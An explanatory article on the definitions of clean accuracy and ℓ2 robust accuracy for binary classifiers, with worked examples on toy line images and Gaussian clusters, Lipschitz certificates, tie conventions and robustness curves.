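# Clean accuracy and ℓ2 robust accuracy of a classifier: definitions and quantifiers

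## The two definitions, symbol by symbol

A binary classifier assigns one of two labels to an input, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan, or "vertical" or "horizontal" for an image of a line. Neural networks, like many older methods, compute a single real number from the input and use its sign to choose the label. The usual way to grade a classifier is to count how often it is right on fresh examples. That count doesn't measure how the classifier handles small changes to those examples. A tiny, well-chosen change to an input can flip the decision of a classifier that does well on ordinary inputs, a discovery that Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, credit to Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Szegedy and colleagues. Robust accuracy is a stricter grade because it counts an example as correct only if the decision is right at the input and at every point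 near it.

In both definitions, an input x is a list of d real numbers (for a grey image, one per pixel), and its label y is either +1 or −1. The data distribution D is a probability distribution over labelled pairs (x, y), so the same x may occur with either label, in which case no classifier can be right every time. The classifier computes a real-valued score f(x), and its decision is the sign of that score.

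"Near" means near in Euclidean length. A perturbation ρ is a vector added to the input, and its length ‖ρ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5. The 2 in ℓ2 refers to these squares. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and a perturbation of length 0.5 can shift one of them by 0.5 or all of them by about 0.009 at once.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, a theoretical study of why trained networks fail to be robust, define the two quantities like this:

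clean accuracy = P( sgn(f(x)) = y )

robust accuracy at radius δ = P( sgn(f(x + ρ)) = y for every ρ with ‖ρ‖ ≤ δ )

In both lines the probability is over a pair (x, y) drawn from D. By convention, the δ-ball of allowed perturbations is closed, so it includes those of length exactly δ. Also by convention, sgn(z) is +1 if z > 0 and −1 otherwise, so a score of zero is classified as −1.

### What is random and what is not

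The pair (x, y) is random, but the perturbation ρ has no distribution. For each pair drawn, we check the classifier's decision at every point of the ball around x. The example counts as correct only if every decision is y, so a single failure makes it count as wrong, however rare or odd that failure is. The ρ that causes the failure can differ from one example to the next. Requiring the same label y across the whole ball is sensible only while the ball is small enough not to reach inputs that deserve a different label.

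The formula doesn't require x + ρ to look like data, or even to be a valid input, but some definitions restrict it. For example, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), which ranks image classifiers by robustness, requires every coordinate of the perturbed image to stay between 0 and 1. This rules out some perturbations, so a classifier's robust accuracy under that definition is at least as high as under the one above.

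The word "robust" also has two meanings here. Brau and colleagues call a classifier robust at a single input when its decision is constant on the ball around that input. Li and colleagues call a whole network δ-robust when its robust accuracy at δ tends to 1 as the dimension d grows.

A one-dimensional example illustrates most of what follows. Let f(x) = x, so the classifier predicts +1 when x > 0 and −1 otherwise, and let D assign probability 1/4 to each of four pairs: (1, +1), (0.3, +1), (−1, −1) and (0.1, −1). The classifier gets the first three right and the last wrong, because it predicts +1 at 0.1 where the label is −1, so its clean accuracy is 3/4.

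At δ = 0.5, the ball around 1 is the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, where every decision is +1, so that example still counts as correct. The ball around 0.3 runs from −0.2 to 0.8 and includes points at or below zero, where the decision is wrong, so that example no longer counts. The ball around −1 contains only negative points, so that example still counts. The fourth example was already misclassified, so robust accuracy is 2/4.

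### What follows from the definitions alone

Every δ-ball contains the zero perturbation, so an example classified correctly at every ρ in the ball is also classified correctly at ρ = 0, which is the clean test. Robust accuracy therefore never exceeds clean accuracy. The two are equal at δ = 0, where the ball contains only the zero perturbation. A larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one, so robust accuracy never rises as δ grows. These results hold for any classifier and any data.

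The zero perturbation also means that a misclassified example can't count as robustly correct. Shifting the misclassified point 0.1 to the left by 0.2 changes the decision to −1, which is right, but the example still fails because the decision at ρ = 0 is wrong.

So the gap between the two accuracies consists of one kind of example only:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy − P( right at x, but wrong somewhere in the δ-ball )

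Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, state the identity in terms of errors. Their robust error is the sum of the natural error and the boundary error. The natural error is the probability that x itself is misclassified. The boundary error is the probability that x is classified correctly but lies within the radius of the decision boundary, the set where the score is zero. In the four-point example at δ = 0.5, the natural error is 1/4, the boundary error is 1/4 and the robust error is 1/2. Classifying more data points correctly lowers the natural error, and moving the boundary away from correctly classified points lowers the boundary error. Their training method, TRADES, is based on this split and has one term in its objective for each error.

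The literature also contains a second, equivalent wording of robust accuracy. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) assign a classifier a robust loss on an example if its decision is wrong at x or is not constant on the ball. They note that this happens exactly when some point of the ball gets a decision other than y. If the decision is wrong at x, then x is such a point. If the decision at x is y but the decision is not constant on the ball, then some other point in the ball gets a decision other than y. Conversely, if some point in the ball gets the wrong decision, then either the decision at x is also wrong or the decision changes between x and that point.

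Both halves of that condition are necessary. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, define the margin loss, which measures only whether the decision changes within the ball and ignores the label. At radius 0.05 no decision in the four-point example changes, so the margin loss is zero, but the robust error is 1/4 because one point is misclassified even without a perturbation. At every radius, a classifier that always outputs +1 has zero margin loss and robust accuracy equal to the share of +1 labels. Brau and colleagues give a similar warning about certificates, which prove that no perturbation in the ball changes the decision but do not prove that the decision is correct. If the classifier is confidently wrong at x, a certificate there shows that it makes the same error throughout the ball.

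### Distance to error

A single number per example covers all of these radii. The wrong region for label y is the set of inputs where the decision is not y. The distance to error of a pair (x, y) is the Euclidean distance from x to that region. It is zero if x is misclassified, and infinite if the wrong region is empty, as it is for a +1 example under the constant classifier. In the running example, the four distances are 1, 0.3, 1 and 0.

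An example whose distance exceeds δ passes the robust test at δ, and one whose distance falls short of δ fails. Apart from exact ties, then,

robust accuracy at δ = P( distance to error > δ )

Statisticians call this a tail probability. The distances depend only on the classifier and the data, and the radius is the cut-off they are compared with.

Sources disagree about ties, where the distance from x to the wrong region is exactly δ, and round values such as δ = 1 do occur, so this case needs an exact rule. Suppose f is continuous, which also guarantees that the probability exists (it may not exist for very irregular decision regions). For a +1 example, the wrong region is the set where f ≤ 0, which is closed and so contains a point at exactly the minimal distance from x. If that distance is δ, the point lies in the closed ball and the example fails. A +1 example therefore survives only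 if its distance is strictly greater than δ.

For a −1 example the wrong region is the set where f > 0, which is open, and no point of it is ever nearest to an x outside it. If some x′ with f(x′) > 0 were nearest, continuity would keep the score positive a little way around x′, including a little way back towards x, and there would be a nearer error after all. So at distance exactly δ the ball comes right up to the wrong region without touching it, and the example survives. For any δ above zero:

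robust accuracy = P( y = +1 and distance > δ ) + P( y = −1 and distance ≥ δ )

(At δ = 0 use clean accuracy instead. A −1 example at distance zero may be misclassified, or it may have a score of exactly 0 and be right.)

At δ = 1, two of the balls in the running example include the tie at 0. The ball around the +1 point at 1 is the interval from 0 to 2. The decision at 0 is −1, so this point fails. The ball around the −1 point at −1 is the interval from −2 to 0. Every decision in it is −1, including the one at 0, so this point passes. Robust accuracy at δ = 1 is 1/4, and the point that passes does so only because of the convention about sgn(0).

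Other conventions treat the tied examples differently. Zhang and colleagues set sign(0) = +1, but their error formulas count a score of zero as a mistake whatever the label, so both examples fail. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on deep learning theory, requires a point's radius to be strictly greater than the perturbation size, so both fail again. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) uses open balls, which exclude perturbations of length exactly δ, so both pass.

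| Convention at δ = 1 | (1, +1) | (−1, −1) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed ball, sgn(0) = −1 | fails | passes | 1/4 |
| Closed ball, sgn(0) = +1 | passes | fails | 1/4 |
| Closed ball, score 0 always an error | fails | fails | 0 |
| Open ball | passes | passes | 2/4 |

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, describe the same discrepancy in terms of sets. For the label −1, the wrong region is all numbers above 0, and there are two ways to expand it by 1. The union of closed balls of radius 1 around its points is all numbers above −1, excluding −1 itself. The set of all points at distance at most 1 from the region also includes −1. The second definition is mathematically more convenient, but, as Pydi and Jog point out, it counts an error even where the perturbation needed would exceed the budget. When the distances have a smooth distribution, the probability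 that a distance exactly equals the budget is zero, and every row of the table would agree.

### One curve for every radius

Robust accuracy starts at clean accuracy and falls as δ grows. In the running example, it is 3/4 for δ below 0.3, 2/4 from 0.3 up to but not including 1, 1/4 at exactly 1, and zero after that. Göpfert and colleagues proposed plotting robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, against the radius, and called the plot a robustness curve.

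The curve matters because two classifiers' curves can cross. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) draw a toy data set and two classifiers that both separate its classes perfectly. At one radius, the first classifier has robust error 0.5 and the second has 0. At twice that radius, the first still has 0.5 but the second has 1. The paper also proves that for any two disjoint lists of radii, there is a distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one has lower robust error at every radius on the first list and the other at every radius on the second.

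The ranking of trained networks can also change with the radius. Risse and colleagues compared five networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, limiting the largest coordinate of each perturbation (its ℓ∞ norm) instead of its Euclidean length. At a radius of 1/255, the network from adversarial training, which trains on inputs perturbed to cause errors, had a robust error of 0.38, against 0.43 for a network trained with a different robust loss. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network had the higher error, 0.92 against 0.73. These figures come from attacks, which search for harmful perturbations but can miss them, so the true errors may be higher. Still, a paper reporting only one of these radii would have ranked the two networks differently depending on which it used. Of the 22 papers on adversarial robustness that Risse and colleagues collected from three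 conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported a single radius. The practice has continued, and in 2026 Scionis and colleagues found that moving away from the customary Euclidean radius shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ranking.

"Robust accuracy" without a radius attached is therefore an incomplete phrase. So is "more robust than", unless one curve lies above the other throughout.

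### A large score is not a large distance

The size of f(x) does not measure a safety margin. Multiplying f by 100 makes every score 100 times larger but leaves every sign unchanged, so the decisions, the wrong regions, the distances and both accuracies stay the same. Replacing f(x) = x with x³ also preserves the signs and distances, but it changes the scores unevenly. The score at 0.3 drops to 0.027, while the score at 1 remains 1.

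What turns a score into a distance is a limit on how fast the score can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

Take a correctly classified +1 example, so f(x) > 0, and let x′ be any point with the wrong decision, so f(x′) ≤ 0. Going from x to x′ the score has to drop by at least f(x), and at a rate of at most L that takes a distance of at least f(x)/L. The −1 case is the same with the signs reversed. So at every correctly classified x

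distance to error ≥ |f(x)| / L

and whenever the right-hand side exceeds δ, the example counts towards robust accuracy at δ without any search through the ball. Multiplying f by 100 multiplies L by 100 as well, and the ratio stays put, as it should. The words "correctly classified" can't be dropped. The ratio is positive at a misclassified point too, where the distance to error is zero. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) builds this into the formula with a factor that is 1 when the decision is right and 0 when it is wrong.

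With more than two classes, there is one score per class, and the gap between the highest and second-highest scores replaces |f(x)|. For Euclidean perturbations, Brau and colleagues divide this gap by L√2, where L now limits how much the whole list of scores can change. The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the highest score falls while the second highest rises.

For a linear classifier, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, the smallest valid L is ‖w‖, the length of w, and the bound is exact. Göpfert and colleagues give the distance from x to the boundary as |f(x)|/‖w‖. With w = (3, 4) and b = 0, the input (1, 0.5) has score 5 and is at distance 1 from the boundary. Even though the bound is exact, the distances will be small if the boundary runs close to the data.

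For networks the bound is usually loose, partly because L is not known exactly. An easily computed estimate of L is the product of the constants of the individual layers. For example, a small network can compute max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0), which equals x. Its first layer sends x to the pair (x, −x) and has constant √2. The next step replaces negative numbers with zero and has constant 1. The last layer subtracts the second entry from the first and has constant √2. The product is 2, although the function has L = 1. With the estimate of 2, the bound at the inputs 1 and −1 is 0.5, half the true distance. At δ = 0.6 it would certify none of the four examples, although two of them pass.

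The bound can be loose even with the best L, because a score may rise steeply in one place and gently in another, and a single constant has to cover the steepest. This looseness comes from the score rather than the decisions, and *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) gives a short argument that a better score always exists. In the two-class case, replace f(x) by the distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on the +1 side and negative on the other. Decisions away from the boundary are unchanged. For two points on the same side, the distances to the boundary differ by no more than the distance between the points. For points on opposite sides, the segment between them crosses the boundary, and each point's distance to the boundary is at most its distance to the crossing, so the two distances sum to at most the length of the segment. The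 new score is therefore 1-Lipschitz, and its absolute value is the distance to the boundary, so the bound is exact. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to approximate such a score, called signed distance classifiers. For a network already trained, however, computing the new score requires finding the distance to the boundary, which was the original difficulty.

### Average distance against accuracy at a radius

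Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, average distances over the data instead of fixing a radius. The distance they use is the length of the smallest perturbation that switches the sign of f at x, which does not depend on the true label. At the misclassified point 0.1, the distance they use is 0.1, while the distance to error is 0. In the running example, their average is (1 + 0.3 + 1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.6, and the average distance to error is 0.575. They note the difference between the two measures and attribute the second, in which the perturbation has to cause a misclassification, to Szegedy and colleagues. Since the average used by Fawzi and colleagues is the larger of the two, the upper bounds they prove for it also hold for the average distance to error.

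The average distance to error equals the area under the robust accuracy curve. In the running example, the curve has height 3/4 over a stretch of 0.3 and height 2/4 over a stretch of 0.7, so the area is 0.225 + 0.35 = 0.575. The average therefore gives every radius equal weight, including radii too large for the perturbation to count as small. If the example at 1 moves out to 10 with its label unchanged, the average rises from 0.575 to 2.825, but robust accuracy at radius 0.5 stays at 2/4. A few inputs far from the boundary can make the average large without making the inputs near it any more robust.

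Accuracy at a single radius has the opposite problem, because with δ = 0.5 it treats distances of 0.49 and 0.01 as the same failure. For this reason, *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani et al., 2016) reports two numbers. The adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose decision changes within the radius, and the adversarial severity is the average distance among those inputs. The paper measures distance by the largest coordinate, which in one dimension equals Euclidean length, so the running example still applies. At radius 0.5, the frequency is 2/4, from the points 0.3 and 0.1, and the severity is 0.2. Bastani et al. consider the frequency usually more important and use the severity to separate networks whose frequencies are close.

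The average distance puts an upper bound on robust accuracy. If robust accuracy at δ is p, then a share p of the examples has a distance of at least δ, so the average distance is at least pδ. Robust accuracy at δ is therefore at most the average distance divided by δ. In the running example, this bound is 0.575 at δ = 1, where the true value is 1/4. At δ = 0.5 the bound is 1.15, which rules out nothing. The average gives no corresponding lower bound, because robust accuracy can be close to zero at almost any radius while the average is large, provided that a small share of the inputs lies far enough away.

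## Ten images of lines: equal clean accuracy, opposite robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy but gives no lower bound. Fawzi and colleagues built a small example in which both can be computed by hand. The data are ten grey images of 5 by 5 pixels, so d = 25. Five images each show a vertical line in a different column and are labelled +1. The other five each show a horizontal line and are labelled −1.

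Each image shows a white line (1) on a black background (0), but every pixel of a vertical image is brighter by a small constant a, and every pixel of a horizontal image is darker by a. With a = 0.02, a vertical image has the value 1.02 on its line and 0.02 elsewhere, and a horizontal image has 0.98 on its line and −0.02 elsewhere. On the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files, 0.02 is about five steps. Each image has probability 1/10.

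So there are two ways to get the label right: look at the direction of the line, or add up the brightness.

### Adding up the pixels

The first classifier uses brightness:

f(x) = (sum of the pixels)/√d − 1

The pixels of a vertical image sum to 5 × 1.02 + 20 × 0.02 = 5.5, so its score is 5.5/5 − 1 = 0.1. The pixels of a horizontal image sum to 4.5, so its score is −0.1. The classifier labels all ten images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 100%.

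This classifier is linear, with 25 weights of 1/5 each. The weight vector has length 1, so the absolute value of an image's score equals its distance to the decision boundary, which is 0.1 for every image. The smallest perturbation that makes the classifier misclassify a vertical image subtracts 0.02 from each pixel and has length √(25 × 0.02²) = 0.1. The result is a pure white vertical line on pure black, with a score of 0, which the classifier wrongly labels −1. Adding 0.02 to each pixel of a horizontal image also brings the score to 0, where −1 is the correct decision, but adding any more makes the decision wrong. Robust accuracy is therefore 100% for δ below 0.1, 50% at δ = 0.1 and 0% above it.

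In general the distance is √d·a, which is 5a here. If a were 0.0002, the distance would be 0.001, and clean accuracy would still be 100%. Perfect clean accuracy therefore does not guarantee any level of robust accuracy at any radius above zero.

A different choice of weights doesn't help much. Averaging the five vertical images gives 0.22 in every pixel, and averaging the five horizontal ones gives 0.18, so the two averages are 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 apart. If a linear classifier is right on all ten images, its average distance to error is half the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the length of the weight vector. A linear score changes by at most that length per unit of distance, so the average distance to error is at most 0.1. Fawzi and colleagues prove this limit in general and note that the pixel-summing classifier attains it. At δ = 0.5, a linear classifier with perfect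 clean accuracy therefore has robust accuracy of at most 0.1/0.5 = 20%, or two images out of ten.

Their upper limit on the average distance to the boundary loosens as soon as the classifier may make mistakes. With one error in ten, it rises from 0.1 to about 1, although they point out that it is no longer exact in that case.

### Comparing distances

The second classifier keeps all ten images in store and compares distances to them:

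f(x) = (distance to the nearest horizontal image) − (distance to the nearest vertical image)

It comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which also divides by a constant that doesn't affect the sign. Neither paper applies it to the line images, so the numbers that follow are worked out here.

Each of the ten images is at distance zero from its own class and at a positive distance from the other class, so this classifier also classifies all ten correctly.

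To find how far each image is from error, compare a vertical image with a horizontal one, pixel by pixel:

- Four pixels lie only on the vertical line, where the values are 1.02 and −0.02. They differ by 1.04.
- Four pixels lie only on the horizontal line, where the values are 0.02 and 0.98. They differ by 0.96.
- The crossing pixel and the 16 background pixels differ by 0.04.

The squares add up to 4 × 1.0816 + 4 × 0.9216 + 17 × 0.0016 = 8.04, so the images are √8.04 ≈ 2.84 apart. This holds for all 25 pairs of opposite images.

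If a vertical image moves by less than half that distance, about 1.42, it stays within 1.42 of where it started and more than 1.42 from every horizontal image, so the decision stays +1. The same argument works for horizontal images. Yang and colleagues use it to prove that if opposite classes are at least 2r apart, comparing distances gives perfect robust accuracy out to radius r, apart from ties at exactly r.

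For the line images, 1.42 is also the exact distance to error. The midpoint between a vertical and a horizontal image is a cross with a white centre, half-grey arms and a black background. It is equally far from both images, so its score is 0, and moving past it from one image towards the other changes the decision. No classifier can keep all ten images correct beyond this radius, because any decision at the cross is wrong for one of the two images.

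Finding the smallest harmful perturbation is harder for less symmetrical data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) gives a method that solves one optimisation problem for each stored image of the other class and takes the smallest result. This method runs in polynomial time, whereas the same problem is NP-hard for common neural networks.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
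|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the pixels | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Compares distances | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perturbation of length 0.5 may not count as small here. The line images have lengths of about 2.2 to 2.3, so 0.5 is more than a fifth of an image's length, while 0.1 is under 5%. As a cautious rule of thumb, Fawzi and colleagues assume that a perturbation leaves the true class unchanged if its length is at most a tenth of the average distance to the nearest example of the other class. For the line images this gives a radius of 0.28, at which the first classifier already fails on all ten images and the second on none.

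The robust accuracy curves are steps because, for each classifier, all ten images are the same distance from the nearest misclassified input. Göpfert and colleagues construct a similar case with a curved boundary. Every point is at Euclidean distance 1 from the boundary, so the robust error jumps from zero to one at that radius.

### Brightness or orientation

The first classifier's score depends only on brightness. Shuffling the 25 pixels of a vertical image destroys the line but leaves the score at 0.1. Without the brightness difference (a = 0), the classifier gives all ten images a score of 0 and the label −1, so half its decisions are wrong.

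The second classifier depends almost entirely on orientation. Comparing squared distances instead of distances gives the same decisions, and half the difference between the squares simplifies to

(largest column sum − largest row sum) + 2a × (sum of all pixels − 5)

On a vertical image, the first part is 5.1 − 1.1 = 4 and the second is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, so orientation contributes nearly all of the total. With a = 0, the classifier still classifies all ten images correctly.

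*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the general pattern that a classifier that uses an unnecessary feature can be very accurate but won't be robust. Calling brightness unnecessary is a judgement about the task, though, and the ten images alone aren't enough to justify it. Suppose the true label depended on brightness, with +1 for any image whose pixels sum to more than 5 and −1 otherwise. Then the true label of the darkened vertical image would be −1, and the first classifier would be right to change its decision.

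Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions of adversarial error. These compare the decision at the perturbed point with one of three things: the decision at the original point, the true label of the original point, or the true label of the perturbed point. Robust accuracy uses the second comparison. They prefer the third, which would reverse the ranking if brightness determined the true label. The first classifier would then never be wrong, while the second would err by still giving the label +1 to a vertical image darkened by 0.03 per pixel. The table therefore relies on the judgement that a slightly darker vertical line is still a vertical line, which seems safe here.

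The distance-comparing classifier's perfect scores depend on having stored every image in the distribution, a weakness that neither accuracy measures. Two vertical images differ by 1 in ten pixels, so they are √10 ≈ 3.16 apart, further than the 2.84 between a vertical and a horizontal image. If one vertical image is missing from the store, the classifier mislabels it, because the nearest stored image is horizontal. The same happens if any other of the ten images is missing.

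Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, observe that classifiers that copy the label of the nearest stored example are robust when opposite labels are far apart and test points lie close to the stored ones. Here, the missing image violates the second condition. The same problem limits the practical use of the theorem of Yang and colleagues. They measured distance by the largest coordinate difference in four standard image collections and found that, apart from a few duplicate or noisy examples, opposite classes were at least three times the usual attack radius apart. This is good evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists for those images, but it doesn't show how to find one from a training sample.

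### A quadratic classifier that stores nothing

Fawzi and colleagues use a quadratic classifier for the comparison, and they work it out for images of 2 by 2 pixels. With x₁ and x₂ in the first column and x₃ and x₄ in the second, it is

f(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄

This factorises as (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), the product of the differences along the two diagonals. Adding the same amount to every pixel changes neither difference, so brightness does not affect the score. The score is 1 on vertical images and −1 on horizontal ones, whatever the value of a.

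To change the decision, an attack has to bring one of the differences to zero. The smallest perturbation that does this moves the values of two diagonally opposite pixels towards each other by 1/2 each, and has length 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. This figure is derived rather than measured. On the same images with a = 0.05, a perturbation of length 0.1 is again enough to bring the pixel-summing classifier to the point of error. The best possible distance is half the gap between opposite images, or 0.714, so the quadratic classifier is very nearly optimal.

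It also extends to the 5 by 5 images, though the paper doesn't do this. The score is the sum of the squares of the five column sums minus the sum of the squares of the five row sums. It is 20 on every vertical image and −20 on every horizontal one. The distance to error is √2 ≈ 1.414, compared with the best possible 1.418. Unlike the distance-comparing classifier, this one needs no stored images.

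Linear classifiers can't do this because they separate the classes only through their average images, which are almost identical here. A quadratic classifier can also use products of pairs of pixels, which differ between the classes because bright pixels occur together down a column in one class and along a row in the other.

### The same gap on handwritten digits

Fawzi and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with each image scaled to length 1. Four nonlinear support vector machines, an older type of classifier, made no errors on the training images. The estimated average perturbations needed to change their decisions on those images were 0.16, 0.19, 0.24 and 0.32, so the largest was twice the smallest even though all four classifiers had the same clean accuracy. These estimates come from a search, so the true distances may be smaller.

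Such classifiers have the same clean accuracy, so high clean accuracy is no reason to expect training to produce a robust one. Li and colleagues prove that in one setting, training leads networks to a fragile solution even though a robust one exists.

An attack that fools one accurate classifier may not fool another. Darkening a vertical image by 0.03 per pixel fools the pixel-summing classifier, but not the one that compares distances. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proposes that an institution could defend itself after an attack by switching to another model of similar accuracy that behaves differently. This helps only if the second model fails on different inputs.

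### A decision that never changes

A classifier can also be stable but inaccurate. Let f(x) = 1 for every input. This classifier is right only on the five vertical images, so its clean accuracy is 50%. No perturbation changes its decision, so its robust accuracy is also 50% at every radius.

The constant classifier is stable on every input but robust only on the half it classifies correctly, as *Beyond Robustness* (2021) defines those terms. Zhang and colleagues split error into natural error and boundary error. The constant classifier's error is all natural error, while the pixel-summing classifier's error at δ = 0.5 is all boundary error.

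The constant classifier would rank first on the average distance used by Fawzi and colleagues, which ignores labels, and they have to exclude such classifiers from their theorems by assumption. Wang and colleagues note that only a constant classifier can keep every point of the input space at least some minimum distance from a change of decision.

The constant classifier has higher robust accuracy than the other two only at larger radii. It exceeds the pixel-summing classifier at any δ above 0.1 and the distance-comparing classifier at any δ above 1.42. When δ is above 1.42, the highest robust accuracy any classifier can reach on these images is 50%. If a vertical image passes the robust test, the classifier must output +1 at the halfway cross between that image and each horizontal image, so all five horizontal images fail.

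## Two Gaussian clusters: exact formulas and a limit for every classifier

With ten images, we can compute both accuracies by counting. For a continuous distribution, we have to integrate over it and search a ball around every point, which is impossible by hand in most cases. We can do it for two Gaussian clusters, so they appear throughout the theory of robust classification.

Draw the label y as +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each, and then set

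x = yμ + σξ

Here μ is a fixed vector, σ is a positive number, and ξ is a standard Gaussian vector, which has d independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. The +1 examples form a cloud centred at μ, and the −1 examples form a cloud centred at −μ, both with standard deviation σ in every direction. The classifier has the linear score f(x) = w·x, the sum of the coordinates of x weighted by those of w.

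In the formulas, Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian random variable is at most t. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.841 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. By symmetry, Φ(−t) = 1 − Φ(t).

### The worst perturbation of a linear score

The decision at x + ρ is right when y times the score is positive, and this product splits into two parts:

y w·(x + ρ) = y w·x + y w·ρ

Only the last term depends on the perturbation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·ρ| is at most ‖w‖‖ρ‖, so the last term is at least −δ‖w‖. The perturbation ρ = −yδw/‖w‖ reaches this bound. It has length δ and points directly toward the decision boundary, in a direction that depends on the label but not on x. An example therefore passes the robust test exactly when y w·x exceeds δ‖w‖, apart from ties, which have probability zero here. Checking this condition requires no search through the ball.

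It remains to find how often that happens. Substituting for x gives y w·x = w·μ + yσ w·ξ, which is a Gaussian number with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖. Therefore

clean accuracy = Φ( w·μ / (σ‖w‖) )

robust accuracy at radius δ = Φ( (w·μ/‖w‖ − δ) / σ )

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves the result by the same steps. The distance from a class centre to the boundary is w·μ/‖w‖. The attack shortens that distance by δ, and Φ converts the remaining distance, divided by σ, into a probability.

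With ‖μ‖ = 2, σ = 1 and w = μ, the curve is:

| δ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.7% | 93.3% | 84.1% | 50% | 15.9% |

At δ = 2 the attack can shift every input by −yμ. This makes the two clusters coincide at the origin, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Kumano excludes this case by requiring the radius to be smaller than ‖μ‖. At larger radii, the linear classifier does worse than a constant one, which gets 50% at every radius.

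The dimension d doesn't appear in either formula. The noise has a typical length of σ√d, about 55 in the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour photograph, while the class centres are only 4 apart. The classifier still gets 97.7% because only the part of the noise along w affects the score, and that part has standard deviation 1 in any dimension. The full length of a perturbation aimed along w affects the score. Random perturbations of the same length are mostly perpendicular to w, so they do far less harm.

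### Equal noise gives one ranking

Both accuracies of a linear classifier on these clusters depend on w only through its angle to μ, because w·μ/‖w‖ equals ‖μ‖ times the cosine of that angle. A smaller angle raises both accuracies, so the classifier with the higher clean accuracy also has the higher robust accuracy at every radius. At 60 degrees, the class centres are at distance 1 from the boundary, so clean accuracy is 84.1% and robust accuracy at δ = 1 is 50%. For w = μ, they are 97.7% and 84.1%.

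Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, calculate how adversarial training affects linear classifiers of two such clusters when the number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension. For Euclidean perturbations and equal noise, adversarial training leaves clean accuracy unchanged if some linear classifier separates the training data with a margin larger than the attack radius, and improves it otherwise. When they limit the largest coordinate of the perturbation instead of its Euclidean length, adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even with equal noise.

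The rankings agree only when the score has no constant term. Adding a very large constant to the score makes the classifier predict the same class for every input. This classifier has the lowest clean accuracy of those above but the highest robust accuracy at δ = 3.

### Unequal noise can reverse the ranking

Suppose now that the noise differs between directions. Let s be the standard deviation of the score w·x within a class. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi give the general formulas, which for Euclidean perturbations are

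clean accuracy = Φ( w·μ / s )

robust accuracy at radius δ = Φ( (w·μ − δ‖w‖) / s )

With equal noise, s was always σ‖w‖. With unequal noise, a classifier can have a high ratio of w·μ to s either because the class centres are far from its boundary or because the noise across its boundary is small. For the same ratio, clean accuracy is the same in both cases, but robust accuracy differs because an attack moves points a fixed distance toward the boundary, however small the noise is.

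In an example with two features, the precise feature has mean 0.5 times the label and standard deviation 0.1, and the strong feature has mean 3 times the label and standard deviation 1.5. A classifier that uses only the precise feature has clean accuracy Φ(5), or about one error in 3.5 million. At δ = 1 its robust accuracy is Φ(−5), so it fails on nearly every input. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has clean accuracy Φ(2) = 97.7% and robust accuracy Φ(2/1.5) = 90.9% at δ = 1. The two classifiers have the same robust accuracy, 96.3%, at a radius of about 0.32.

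Like brightness in the line images, the precise feature separates the classes almost perfectly, but by a distance shorter than the radius.

Most classifiers would use both features. The highest clean accuracy comes from weighting each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 50 for the precise feature and 1.33 for the strong one. The highest robust accuracy comes from a similar rule, with a constant τ added to each variance:

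weight = mean / (variance + τ)

The value of τ is zero at radius δ = 0 and grows with δ. In this example, τ is about 0.92 at δ = 1, so the precise feature's variance rises from 0.01 to 0.93, and its weight drops to 0.54. The strong feature's variance rises only from 2.25 to 3.17, and its weight is 0.95.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Precise feature only | 99.99997% | 0.00003% |
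| Strong feature only | 97.7% | 90.9% |
| Both, weighted for clean accuracy | 99.999996% | 0.005% |
| Both, weighted for robust accuracy | 98.6% | 92.2% |

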